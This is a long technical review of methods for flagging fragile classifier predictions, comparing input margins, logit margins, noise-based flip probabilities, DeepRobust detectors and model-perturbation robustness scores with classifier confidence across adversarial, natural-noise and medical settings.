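In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) considers a detector that either assigns a class or rejects the input. The detector succeeds on an image if it classifies the original correctly and either correctly classifies or rejects every altered version within distance ε. He proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is correct for every altered version within ε/2. When the detector rejects an input, the classifier searches within ε/2 of that input for one that the detector accepts, and uses its class. The search can always succeed because the original image is within that distance.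 Any other accepted input it finds is within ε of the original, so the detector must have classified it correctly.

The search would take far too long in practice. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. A claim to detect attacks at distance ε should therefore be as surprising as a claim to classify correctly at ε/2. He applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any then known. For example, a claim of 75% robust accuracy at a straight-line distance of 2.9 implied a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best existing one reached 30%. Tramèr's main explanation is that most developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not against attackers who adapt to the detector.

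To prove the other direction, Tramèr uses vulnerability detection, turning a robust classifier into a detector that rejects every input with a differently classified neighbour within ε/2. Suppose an attacker takes a correctly classified image with an input margin above ε/2 and alters it by up to ε, so that the classifier assigns it a different class. The point halfway between the original and the altered image is within ε/2 of both, so it has the same class as the original. The altered image therefore has a differently classified neighbour within ε/2, and the detector rejects it.

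However, this detector also rejects every vulnerable image, even if nobody has altered it. With exact margins, the most robust CIFAR-10 network could withstand attacks of up to 16/255 on about 68% of images, but it would accept and correctly classify only 68% of unaltered images, down from 92%.

Researchers still propose detectors based on instability. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) describes sliding a small square mask across an image and checking whether the prediction changes. Covering part of an unaltered image had little effect in the example shown, while attacked images were much less stable. This would be expected if attacks leave images just across the decision boundary. An attacker who knows about the mask could try to push the image further across, so the method needs testing against such attackers.

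### Attackers who know about the score

If an attacker changes an image's class by altering it within distance ε, the altered image is itself vulnerable at ε, because the original lies within ε of it and is classified differently. A flag based on the exact input margin would always catch the altered image, but the logit margin doesn't guarantee this. Its high correlations with the input margin were measured on unaltered test images, and an attacker could search specifically for an altered image with the wrong class and a large logit margin. Ngnawé and colleagues left such images for later work.

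They found that the altered images from their own attacks had very small logit margins. For one CIFAR-10 network, 99% of these margins were at most about 0.01, while the threshold for flagging was 1.20. But this is weak evidence, because the FAB attack looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction, where the two highest logits are almost equal. An attacker who can make a larger change has no reason to stop there.

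Even a proven lower bound on the input margin does not show that an input is genuine. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an altered image can have such a bound too. If the attacker has moved the image well past the boundary, the nearest input that the classifier labels differently may be one that gets the correct class. Their theorem states that the existence of a bound alone gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input. If a user knows how far an attacker can move an input, a margin above that limit rules out an attack that changed the class, though the prediction may still be wrong for other reasons.

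Cullen and colleagues also warn that these bounds can help an attacker by showing where flips cannot occur, and recommend sharing them only with trusted people. The same precaution makes sense for logit margins, since a public score would show attackers which inputs are likely to be easiest to flip.

### Work since 2024

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the comparison between logit margins and input margins on a similar scale. In the most direct extension, *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) used logit margins to identify fragile predictions on 143 microscope slides of lung cancer, and gave slides with small margins more weight in training. They report Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation.

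These figures look similar to those of Ngnawé and colleagues, but they measure the agreement between features and logits. That is the easier part of the problem, because the distance to a border in feature space follows directly from the logits and the last layer's weights. The earlier layers also affect whether the logit margin predicts how much an attacker would have to change a slide. Sabouri Rad and colleagues also trained their networks with disturbances to the features, rather than with the adversarial training behind the 2024 results.

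*Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) extends the idea to object detectors, which locate people and things in an image. It aims to predict, from the unaltered image, how much searching an attacker will need to do to make the detector miss a person. Its score comes from a formula, so unlike the learned score of Ngnawé and colleagues, it needs no attack results for training. Search effort also differs from input margin, since an image with a small margin may still take a long search to attack if the few changes that work are hard to find.

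New training methods may alter the relationship between the two margins again. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) proposes one training penalty for when the correct class's logit leads by less than 1, and another for predictions that change when the input does. The first penalty acts on the logit margin, which a network could increase by scaling up its logits without moving the decision boundary. Uniform scaling would preserve the ranking of inputs by logit margin, but increasing some margins more than others could change it. Anyone who wants to use such a network's logit margins to flag vulnerable inputs would first need to compare them with attack distances.

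## Can a score flag predictions that ordinary noise would change?

Unlike attacks, sensor noise, measurement errors and data-entry mistakes are not chosen to change a prediction. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that the distance to the nearest point where the predicted class changes is not a valid measure of robustness to these perturbations. They propose calculating the probability that a realistic perturbation changes the prediction.

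### The nearer boundary can belong to the safer prediction

The input margin depends only on the closest point of the decision boundary, so it doesn't reflect how the shape of the rest of the nearby boundary affects the flip probability.

Suppose a classifier uses two measurements, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. Input A is at a distance of 1 from a single straight decision boundary, so noise changes its prediction with probability 1 − Φ(1) = 0.16. Input B is at the centre of a square whose four sides are decision boundaries, each 1.3 away. Each measurement stays between its two sides with probability 2Φ(1.3) − 1 = 0.806, so both do with probability 0.806² = 0.65, and noise changes the prediction the other 35% of the time. Ranking the inputs by distance to the nearest boundary would flag A first, although noise changes B's prediction more than twice as often.

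The ranking also depends on the amount of noise:

| Standard deviation of the noise | A flips | B flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 16% | 35% |
| 2 | 31% | 77% |

When the noise is small compared with both distances, the closest boundary matters most and the input margin ranks the inputs correctly. With more noise, the number of boundaries matters more, and this effect grows with the number of measurements. If B had ten measurements instead of two, each with sides at 1.3, noise of standard deviation 1 would flip its prediction 88% of the time.

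Scher and Trügler add that noise is often larger in some directions than in others. If the standard deviation of the noise perpendicular to A's boundary were halved, A would flip only 2.3% of the time, regardless of the noise parallel to the boundary. This problem affects even linear classifiers, whose boundaries are straight.

### Describing the noise

The flip probability is one minus the average-case robustness, except that the noise distribution can differ between inputs. For example, a temperature sensor may be less accurate in hot weather, and an error in a percentage cannot take it below 0 or above 100. For a feature with categories, the user can specify how often each category gets recorded as another. Choosing these distributions requires someone who knows how the data were produced.

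Calculating the score does not require knowing the true class. Scher and Trügler give the example of an insurer whose classifier rejects an applicant. It may be hard to say whether the rejection was correct, but if the applicant challenges it, the insurer can show that slightly different data would have led to the same decision. The insurer could also have a person reassess the less robust decisions.

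Scher and Trügler estimate the probability by the Monte Carlo method. The number of features does not affect the standard error, so they are too pessimistic when they warn that the method is bound to fail for inputs with many features because there is too much space to explore. Describing the noise is harder. A full covariance matrix for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million distinct entries, too many to set by expert judgement.

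For decision trees, a user can calculate the score without sampling. A tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so its thresholds divide the space of inputs into boxes. Schweimer and Scher (2022), in *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions*, classify the centre of each box, keep the boxes with the same class as the input, and add up the probabilities that noise moves the input into each one. The calculation for input B worked this way, with two thresholds per measurement and nine boxes.

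The method also works for random forests, but only after merging the thresholds of all the trees. Averaging the robustness of the separate trees would be wrong, because the trees may fail on different inputs. The number of boxes grows quickly; ten features with nine thresholds each give 10 billion. Schweimer and Scher therefore leave out boxes that lie entirely outside a region containing 99% of the noise, which changes the result by at most one percentage point.

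### Flowers, radar and fog

Scher and Trügler compared flip probabilities with distances on two standard datasets. They used a small random forest on Iris (flower measurements, reduced to two species) and a neural network on Ionosphere (radar signals), and drew 10,000 noisy copies of each test input. On both datasets, the two scores ranked some inputs differently, and the correlation between them depended on the amount of noise. The noise level at which they agreed best depended on the classifier, and there is no reason to expect a real sensor to have that level. For Iris, the shape of the noise also changed the scores noticeably.

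These experiments used invented noise. For a more realistic test, Scher and Trügler trained a neural network to predict whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria would be below 10 km. Its inputs were ten weather variables from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a coarse grid. ERA5 also supplies ten alternative versions of the weather for each time, and the spread between them shows how uncertain each variable is and how the variables' errors are related. Scher and Trügler used this spread to estimate the noise separately for each prediction.

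The probability of keeping the same class was almost 1 for many predictions and lower for others, but never below 0.5. The paper treats this as informative because no prediction was more likely than not to change. However, if the boundary is straight, Gaussian noise can never change a prediction more than half the time, because at least half of the noise moves the input away from the boundary or parallel to it. A value below 0.5 requires a boundary that bends around the input, as for B in the last row of the table. The result may therefore show only that the network's boundaries were fairly straight over the range of the noise.

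Ten versions of the weather are also very few for estimating the noise in ten variables. Their deviations from their average span at most nine dimensions, so noise estimated from them leaves at least one combination of the variables unchanged. A prediction sensitive to that combination would look more robust than it is.

### Rotated photographs

Independent noise on each pixel does not capture all the ways photographs vary. Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels in each direction. In one example, a network recognises a bird but classifies rotated copies as an airplane, a cat and a dog. Another picture of a bird gets the same class at every angle they show.

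They define the neighbour accuracy of an image as the share of correct predictions among the image and its variants. They call an image weak if its neighbour accuracy is below 0.75 or, in a stricter version, below 0.50. On CIFAR-10, 42% of test images were weak at the 0.75 cutoff and 20% at the 0.50 cutoff.

An image can be weak without being fragile. If a network assigns the same wrong class to an image and all its variants, the prediction never changes, but the neighbour accuracy is zero. One of the CIFAR-10 networks, a ResNet, misclassified about 11% of test images, and about 24% of all test images were weak at the 0.50 cutoff. Misclassified images could therefore make up as much as 44% of the weak ones.

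Zhong and colleagues built two detectors, together called DeepRobust. The white-box detector needs access to the classifier's internals. To build it, they first calculated the neighbour accuracy of every training image, using 50 variants of each. They then trained a small network to predict whether an image was weak from its features, which are the output of the classifier's second-to-last layer. The trained detector can check a new image without generating any variants.

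This can work because the features of weak images tend to be nearer to other classes. The pattern agrees with a general result in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) that a change to the input can flip the prediction only if the combined movement of the two classes' scores is at least as large as the original lead.

The black-box detector needs only the classifier's predictions. It creates 15 variants of the new image, runs the classifier on them, and adds up the squares of each class's share of the predictions. The sum is 1 if all variants get the same class and lower if they get different ones. The detector flags images with a low sum. On CIFAR-10 this took about half a millisecond per image.

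The tests covered three networks on each of CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). Precision is the share of flagged images that are weak, and recall is the share of weak images that the detector flags. The table gives both for the ResNets, with some values calculated from the counts that Zhong and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Cutoff | White-box precision | White-box recall | Black-box precision | Black-box recall |
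|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 83% | 75% | 95% | 93% |
| SVHN | 0.75 | 73% | 78% | 96% | 95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.75 | 87% | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 66% | 52% | 64% | 60% |
| SVHN | 0.50 | 68% | 50% | 68% | 66% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.50 | 79% | 79% | 81% | 79% |

The black-box results at the 0.75 cutoff are excellent but unsurprising. Weakness is defined by how the classifier handles random variants, and the detector uses 15 such variants, so it is essentially making a small Monte Carlo estimate of the quantity it has to predict.

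The much poorer results at 0.50 probably come from the sum of squares, which ignores which class is correct. If 70% of an image's variants get the correct class and 30% get one wrong class, the sum is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. It is also 0.58 if 30% get the correct class and 70% get one wrong class. At a cutoff of 0.75 both images are weak, so the detector doesn't need to separate them. At 0.50 only the second is weak, but the detector cannot tell them apart. To find out only whether the prediction would change, one can count how many variants keep the original class.

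The white-box results are more impressive because the detector judges an image without seeing any variants of it. But its headline F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) overstate its performance when most images are weak. For one Fashion-MNIST network, about 71% of images were weak at the 0.75 cutoff. Flagging every image would have given an F1 of 0.83, and the white-box detector achieved 0.86.

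Zhong and colleagues also compared their detectors with the classifier's confidence. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, flagging low-confidence images had a precision of 86% but caught only 24% of the weak images. However, the confidence threshold they chose flagged 1,424 images, while the white-box detector flagged 4,608. A fairer comparison would have set both methods to flag the same number of images.

### Rain and fog on the road

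The white-box detector did less well on driving. Zhong and colleagues tested it on three networks that predict a steering angle from driving-simulator images. They added artificial heavy rain to half of the image variants and fog to the other half. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within a set tolerance of the recorded angle.

At the 0.75 cutoff, the detector's precision and recall were 80% and 78% on the network where it did best, 68% and 45% on the second, and 50% and 36% on the third. On the third network, it missed nearly two thirds of the weak images, and half of its warnings were false. Even its best result was only slightly better than flagging every image. About 59% of that network's images were weak, so flagging them all would have given an F1 of 0.74, compared with the detector's 0.79.

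Zhong and colleagues considered the black-box detector too slow for a moving car. Its measure of agreement between variants also does not work for predicted angles, because two of them are almost never exactly equal.

### What fragile images look like

Han and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 images with the lowest average-case robustness tended to have neutral colours, with the object similar in colour to the background. The most robust images were bright, with strong contrast between object and background.

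To check this impression, they trained a small network to distinguish the 25 highest-scoring from the 25 lowest-scoring images of each class, as ranked by their MMSE estimates. It was right for 92% of held-out test images. When they chose the groups by softmax probability instead, the same kind of network was right for only 58%. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 74% and 55%.

Han and colleagues conclude that average-case robustness is better than softmax at identifying images that are vulnerable to noise. The experiment more directly shows that high-scoring and low-scoring images look different, because the small network learned to reproduce groups that the score itself had defined. It would have done just as well with groups defined by overall brightness, even if brightness had nothing to do with whether predictions flip. A test of flagging would add fresh noise to the images and count how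 many of the low-scoring predictions changed.

The CIFAR-10 test was also small. The two groups contained 500 images, of which 10% were used for testing, so 58% accuracy means 29 correct out of 50. Guessing would do at least that well about 16% of the time. The CIFAR-100 test had 500 images but less extreme groups. That dataset has only 100 test images per class, so the two groups together made up half of it, compared with 5% for CIFAR-10. This may partly explain why accuracy fell from 92% to 74%.

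### Differences between classes

Han and colleagues found that average-case robustness also varied between classes. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 was much more robust for frogs than for airplanes. On Fashion-MNIST, a small network was much less robust for pullovers than for sandals. Pullovers resemble coats and shirts, which are also classes in that dataset, so a little noise may change the prediction from one to another. Robustness differed between classes on MNIST and CIFAR-100 too.

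An overall average would hide these differences. They also mean that a single threshold will send far more airplanes than frogs to a reviewer. Setting a separate threshold for each class would even out the numbers, but the user would then accept airplane predictions that are more likely to flip than some of the flagged frog predictions. A single threshold is better for finding predictions that noise would change.

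### Realistic changes in medical data

Much of the recent work on realistic changes is medical. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) uses the same kind of probability, with changes drawn at random from within a fixed distance of the image. The user still has to choose the distribution, and a convincing one is hard to build. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026) adds simulated noise to CT images to study the effects of low-dose scanning. The simulation leaves out patient movement, how a particular scanner's noise is correlated between pixels, and the effects of reconstructing the image from raw measurements, so a prediction that survives the simulated noise could still change on a real low-dose scan.

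*DeepArrhythmia* (2026) tests a system that classifies heartbeats from an electrocardiogram signal, an image of the trace and numerical measurements. It adds noise to the original signal and then regenerates the image and measurements from the noisy version, so all three change together as they would in practice. Accuracy did not change significantly until the noise reached about one sixteenth of the signal's power. Individual predictions may still have changed at lower noise levels, because accuracy stays the same if noise corrects 50 predictions and spoils 50 others.

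An average flip rate has a similar weakness. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, therefore also reports the share of images for which at least one change flips the model's answer. Suppose a tester tries ten changes on each image and 5% of all trials cause a flip. If the answer flips on the same 5% of images every time, a score could in principle flag exactly those images. If every trial instead has an independent 5% chance of causing a flip, the answer will flip at least once on about 40% of images, and no score could identify them in advance.

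Some changes that should be harmless flip a large share of diagnoses. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the slices in one type of MRI scan changed the diagnosis in 14.4% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 21.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both general-purpose models, and in 67.8% for MedGemma-27B, a model built for medicine. A hospital can flag such cases without a noise model by running each scan in both orders and checking whether the answers differ.

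Running a model twice may take too much compute, so it would help to predict flips from the original input alone. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tests this on multiple-choice medical questions by adding "none of the above" to the options. In one version, this option replaces the correct answer. For 85 of 96 combinations of model and uncertainty measure in that version, the model's original uncertainty was higher on average for answers that later flipped than for those that did not. However, a difference in averages can be statistically clear even when the two groups overlap so much that any useful threshold would also flag many stable answers.

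## Why might a fragile prediction be a wrong one?

Attackers and noisy sensors can change correct predictions as well as wrong ones, so being easy to change is not in itself a sign that a prediction is wrong. Detavernier and De Bock give the main argument for treating it as a sign of error, but their argument concerns changes to the model rather than the input.

A classifier learns a probability distribution P, which differs by an unknown amount from the true distribution Q in the setting where people use it. The best possible prediction for an input is the class most probable under Q. If the predicted class stays the same under large changes to P, it is probably also the best prediction, but if a tiny change to P is enough to alter it, the existing error in P may already have done so. In a 2025 talk, De Bock contrasted this approach with measures of uncertainty, which try to estimate how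 much P and Q actually differ.

The idea grew out of credal classification, in which a classifier uses a set of distributions and outputs every class that at least one of them predicts. Detavernier and De Bock recount that researchers in that field had noticed that ordinary classifiers tend to do worse on inputs for which a credal classifier outputs several classes. But the number of classes in the output depends on the size of the set of distributions, and there is no obviously correct size. Robustness quantification avoids this choice by using as its score the size at which a second class appears in the output.

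### Changing the whole distribution

The simplest way to enlarge the set is epsilon-contamination, which mixes P with a share δ of any other distribution. Detavernier and De Bock call the resulting score global when they apply the mixture to the joint distribution of classes and features.

Let p₁ be the joint probability of the predicted class and the input's exact features, and p₂ the same for the runner-up class. The most damaging distribution to mix in puts all its probability on the runner-up class with those features. The two classes then tie when

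(1 − δ)p₁ = (1 − δ)p₂ + δ.

Writing D for the gap p₁ − p₂, the solution is

δ = D / (1 + D).

A common input might have joint probabilities of 0.030 and 0.010 for two classes, and a rare one 0.0003 and 0.0001. The classifier is 75% confident in both predictions. But D, the difference between the two joint probabilities, is 0.020 for the common input and 0.0002 for the rare one, so their global scores are 0.0196 and 0.0002.

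We have good reason to trust the second prediction less. If P is roughly right, 1,000 training records will contain about 40 cases with the common input's features and probably none with the rare input's. The classifier's 75% for the rare input must therefore come from records that only partly resemble it.

However, the global score can give too much weight to how common an input is. D equals the probability of the input's features multiplied by the gap between the two classes' probabilities given those features. Suppose one input has a probability of 0.05 and a confidence of 60%, while another has a probability of 0.001 and a confidence of 99%. With two classes, the values of D are 0.010 and 0.00098, so the global score rates the 60% prediction as about ten times more robust. If P were exactly right, that prediction would be wrong 40% of the time and the other only 1% of the time. Detavernier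 and De Bock acknowledge that one minus the confidence is the exact probability of an error in this ideal case. A robustness score can therefore detect errors better than confidence only if P is wrong in a way that the score reflects.

Rarity also becomes a bigger problem with more features, because each exact combination of values becomes less probable. For continuous features, such as a weight measured to any number of decimals, the probability of one exact value is zero. Lassance and De Bock note that the global score is then typically zero for every input.

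### Changing the parts of the model

A naive Bayes classifier calculates each joint probability by multiplying the probability of the class by the probability of each feature value given that class. Detavernier and De Bock also define a score that contaminates each of these factors separately and then multiplies them as before. They call it local, meaning that the changes are to the parts of the model. (Both scores are local in the wider sense of describing a single prediction.)

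This score has no simple formula, so the 2026 work on naive Bayes and generative forests finds it by a search that suits many kinds of neighbourhood. For each size δ, it considers the smallest lead that the predicted class ŷ can have over any rival c under any distribution P′ in the neighbourhood B(δ):

R(δ) = min [ P′(ŷ, x) − P′(c, x) ].

At δ = 0, the smallest lead, R, equals D. Enlarging the neighbourhood only adds distributions, so R cannot rise. The score is the first δ at which R reaches zero. A computer can find it by testing the midpoint of the possible range, keeping the half that contains the crossing, and repeating. If the range starts as 0 to 1, twenty rounds narrow it to a width of about a millionth.

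For naive Bayes, each round is easy because the worst case lowers every factor of the predicted class and raises every factor of the rival as far as δ allows. Epsilon-contamination can lower a probability q to (1 − δ)q or raise it to (1 − δ)q + δ. With t = δ/(1 − δ), the classes tie when the product of the rival's factors, each increased by t, equals p₁. Suppose the rival's factors for the common input are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. Then (0.5 + t)(0.1 + t)(0.2 + t) = 0.030, which gives t = 0.082 and δ = 0.076.

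| Input | Predicted class | Other class | Confidence | Global score | Local score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.030 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.010 | 75% | 0.0196 | 0.076 |
| Rare | 0.5 × 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0003 | 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0001 | 75% | 0.0002 | 0.0097 |

The local score is also lower for the rare input, but by a factor of 8 instead of 98.

Testing a model's probabilities one at a time can make its answer seem more robust than it is. De Bock, de Campos and Antonucci (2014) show this in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for MAP Inference in Graphical Models* with a model of two yes/no variables, defined by the probabilities 0.45, 0.2 and 0.9. The most probable combination of answers has a probability of 0.495, and the next has 0.36. Shifting any one or two of the three probabilities by up to 0.06 never changes which combination comes first, but shifting all three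 by a little over 0.05 can.

The choice of neighbourhood also affects the score. Under total variation distance, one of the alternatives in the 2026 paper, each probability can move up or down by as much as δ. At δ = 0.02, a feature value's probability can drop from 0.01 to zero, while contamination would only lower it to 0.0098. The total variation score for naive Bayes can therefore never exceed the smallest of the predicted class's factors, so a single unusual feature value is enough to make a prediction fragile.

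In a generative forest, each branching point in a tree takes a weighted average of its two branches. Detavernier and De Bock change these weights, working from the leaves up and shifting weight at each branching point towards the branch less favourable to the predicted class. They do not change the probabilities at the leaves, so the score does not account for errors in them.

### What a high score guarantees

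Lassance and De Bock state the formal guarantee that if the distance between P and another distribution is smaller than an input's score, both distributions predict the same class for that input. So if the true distribution, Q, is closer to P than the score, the prediction is the best possible.

Even the best possible prediction can be wrong where classes overlap. This could happen even when an input has a high robustness score, particularly if the input is common.

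The guarantee also requires Q to be close enough to P, which is a very strict condition for the global score. Q lies within the neighbourhood only if P doesn't overstate the probability of any combination of class and features by more than a factor of 1 + D. For the common input, P can overstate each probability by at most 2%, even for combinations unrelated to that input. In 500 records, a combination with a true probability of 0.04 will appear about 20 times, give or take 4, so estimating its probability by counting causes errors of around 20%.

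The problem is worse when P gives a small probability to an impossible combination, such as a two-year-old with a driving licence. A naive Bayes classifier might do this because it treats age and licences separately. No neighbourhood with δ below 1 then contains Q, and the global score can never exceed 0.5. The guarantee will therefore seldom apply in practice.

A prediction can still be right when the guarantee does not apply. The score is based on the most damaging change to P for that one input, and the actual error in P is unlikely to be so unfavourable.

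### Fragile predictions that are right

Even when the argument works perfectly, many fragile predictions will be right. Suppose again that a classifier labels tumours malignant above 20 mm, but the true cutoff is 22 mm and size determines the class exactly. The classifier mislabels every tumour between 20 and 22 mm, and these predictions are all fragile because the tumours are within 2 mm of its cutoff. But tumours between 18 and 20 mm are just as close, and the classifier labels them correctly.

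If tumour sizes are evenly spread over this range, flagging every prediction with an input margin below 2 mm catches all the errors, but half of the flags are false alarms. Tumours equally far from the boundary on either side have the same input margin, so the margin cannot separate the errors from the false alarms.

Real classes also usually overlap. Near the true cutoff, malignant and benign tumours might be about equally common, so even the best possible classifier would often be wrong there. Many fragile predictions would then be errors, but switching them to the other class would not help. The sensible response is to get more information, for example from a biopsy.

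### Robust predictions that are wrong

A robustness score starts from the learned distribution, so errors in that distribution can also raise the score. Suppose half of all patients are ill, and a test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. After one positive result, a naive Bayes classifier is 75% confident that the patient is ill, with a global score of 0.23 and a local score of 0.22. Now suppose the records contain the same result twice under different names. The classifier treats the copies as independent evidence, so its confidence rises to 90%, its global score to 0.26 and its local score to 0.27, although the second copy adds no information about the patient.

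Lassance and De Bock similarly warn that their own score, which also depends on the learned probabilities, may favour overconfident predictions. They recommend first calibrating the classifier, which means adjusting its probabilities to match how often it is right.

Classifiers can also ignore features that matter. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) study inputs whose true class has changed while the classifier's output has stayed the same. To find such inputs, they built a reversible image network. It turns an image into one logit per class and many leftover numbers that it does not use for classification. The researchers combined the logits of one image with the leftover numbers of another and ran the network in reverse.

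The resulting images looked like the second image but had exactly the same 1,000 logits as the first. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, within the range of 24.7% to 30.4% for four other networks. A gradient-based search produced similar images for a standard network, ResNet-152, though their logits matched only approximately.

High accuracy does not rule out the problem. In a simpler test, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to classify points in 100 dimensions by whether they lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. It reached 100% accuracy, yet they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. They attribute this to the usual training objective, which doesn't reward a network for using further features once a few are enough to predict the class. They propose training a second classifier on the leftover numbers while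 training the network to make that classifier fail, which pushes information about the class into the logits.

Any score calculated from the logits alone, such as confidence or the logit margin, will be the same for both images, even though the prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. The input margin could still differ, because it depends on how the network classifies nearby images. Jacobsen and colleagues constructed their images, so the experiment does not show how often such errors occur with ordinary photographs.

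Training a network to resist small changes can make the problem worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that networks trained this way were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to changes that alter the true class but not the prediction. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found such changes even within distances where the prediction had been proven to stay the same. Human labellers assigned the altered images to a different class, so the prediction should have changed.

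The proof applies to the original image, and the altered image may have a smaller margin if it lies near the edge of the proven region. Still, the result shows that a larger margin is not always better, because additional robustness past the point where the true class changes only produces errors.

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to features that predict the class well but can persist through changes large enough to alter the true class. For example, if every boat in a set of photographs is on water, a network can recognise boats by the water. Painting out a small boat changes the true class but leaves most of the water in place. The network may then still predict "boat" for an empty sea, and neither an attacker nor camera noise would easily change that wrong prediction.

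### Early tests

De Bock and colleagues published the first evidence that model-perturbation scores are related to errors in 2014. They used 589 photographs of posed faces, a third of them for testing, and tried to recognise 23 muscle movements, such as a raised cheek or parted lips. Separate classifiers for each movement got 87% of the labels right. A model that also considered which movements tend to occur together got 89% right, or about 2.5 mistakes per face. The robustness score was the largest shift that all the numbers in this second model could undergo without changing any of the 23 labels.

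De Bock and colleagues grouped the test faces by the number of mistakes, from none to four, and found that the median score fell with each additional mistake. The score also varied with the emotion on the face, in line with their expectation that surprise is easier to recognise than anger. However, the medians do not show how much the groups overlap, and the paper reports no AUROC or similar measure of how well the score separates them.

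In a second experiment, they trained 50 naive Bayes classifiers on each of 18 public datasets, including medical diagnoses, credit decisions and handwritten digits. They calculated the local score for every test case and grouped the cases by score into bins 0.01 wide. Accuracy clearly tended to rise with robustness. But neither experiment compared the score with the model's own probability for its prediction, so that probability might have predicted accuracy equally well.

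Detavernier and De Bock made that comparison in their 2025 experiments, using artificial data that let them control the training set size and the amount of distribution shift. The data had three classes and four features with two to four values each, making 72 possible inputs. The test distribution combined a structured distribution (70%), in which each class strongly favoured one value of each feature, with a random one (30%). The training distribution mixed the test distribution with a second random one, whose share was 0%, 20% or 40%. For each combination of share and training set size (25, 50 or 100 records), they trained 100 naive Bayes classifiers and tested them on the same 1,000 records.

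The global and local scores were compared with five measures of uncertainty. Two were confidence and entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally probable. The other three came from retraining the classifier on ten resampled versions of the training set.

With 100 records and no shift, the robustness scores were competitive with the uncertainty measures. As the training sets shrank and the shift grew, the accuracy-rejection curves for the uncertainty measures fell. The curves for the robustness scores dropped considerably only with 25 records and a 40% share, and they varied less from one training set to another. For small training sets, the local score was slightly better without shift, and the global score was better with shift.

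This result fits the argument that robustness scores should be most useful when P is far from Q. But the experiment favoured the scores, because the shift was a mixture with another distribution, which is almost exactly the kind of change that epsilon-contamination measures. A new scanner or a different group of patients might change the data in other ways.

The random distributions probably also concentrated the errors on rare inputs. They spread their probability over all 216 combinations of class and features, so in the test data the random part supplied only about 1% of the probability of the most common combination but nearly all of the probability of the rarest. Naive Bayes cannot learn such random patterns well, and the global score is low for rare inputs by construction. Rare inputs may also have more errors in real data, but that has to be checked, and some of the differences between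 robustness and uncertainty scores on real data have been small.

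## Does a robustness score add anything to the classifier's confidence?

Every classifier in the experiments so far already outputs a confidence with each prediction, without extra computation. A robustness score is worth adding for error detection only if it ranks predictions better than the confidence does, or catches errors that the confidence misses. Only tests on real data can show whether it does either.

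### Fourteen small datasets

In their March 2026 comparison, Detavernier and De Bock used 14 public datasets with 148 to 3,000 records each, on subjects such as credit, student grades and solar flares. They trained a naive Bayes classifier and a generative forest on each dataset, usually using 60% of the records. They then ranked the predictions for the remaining records by eight scores: the global and local robustness scores and six measures of uncertainty.

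Three of the uncertainty measures come directly from the class probabilities: the confidence, the gap between the two highest probabilities, and the entropy. On the ten datasets with two classes, these three produce the same ranking. The other three measures come from an ensemble of ten retrained classifiers, as in the earlier experiments on artificial data. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, and aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the ten classifiers' entropies. Epistemic uncertainty is total uncertainty minus aleatoric uncertainty, and it is large when the ten classifiers disagree.

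The local score had the highest AU-ARC on 6 of the 14 datasets with naive Bayes and on 7 with generative forests. In a harder test, naive Bayes learned from only 50 records, and each feature value in those records had a 20% chance of being replaced by a wrong one. The local score was best on 9 datasets in this test. The global score was best only once across all three tests.

The table below also compares the robustness score directly with the classifier's confidence, because being the best of eight is not quite the right criterion for someone deciding whether to replace the confidence they already have. Its last three columns are averages of the AU-ARCs that Detavernier and De Bock report for the 14 datasets.

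| Test | Local score best of eight | Local score beats confidence | Mean, confidence | Mean, total uncertainty | Mean, local score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 6 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.887 |
| Generative forests | 7 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 0.847 | 0.879 | 0.896 |
| Naive Bayes, 50 corrupted records | 9 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 0.829 | 0.834 | 0.842 |

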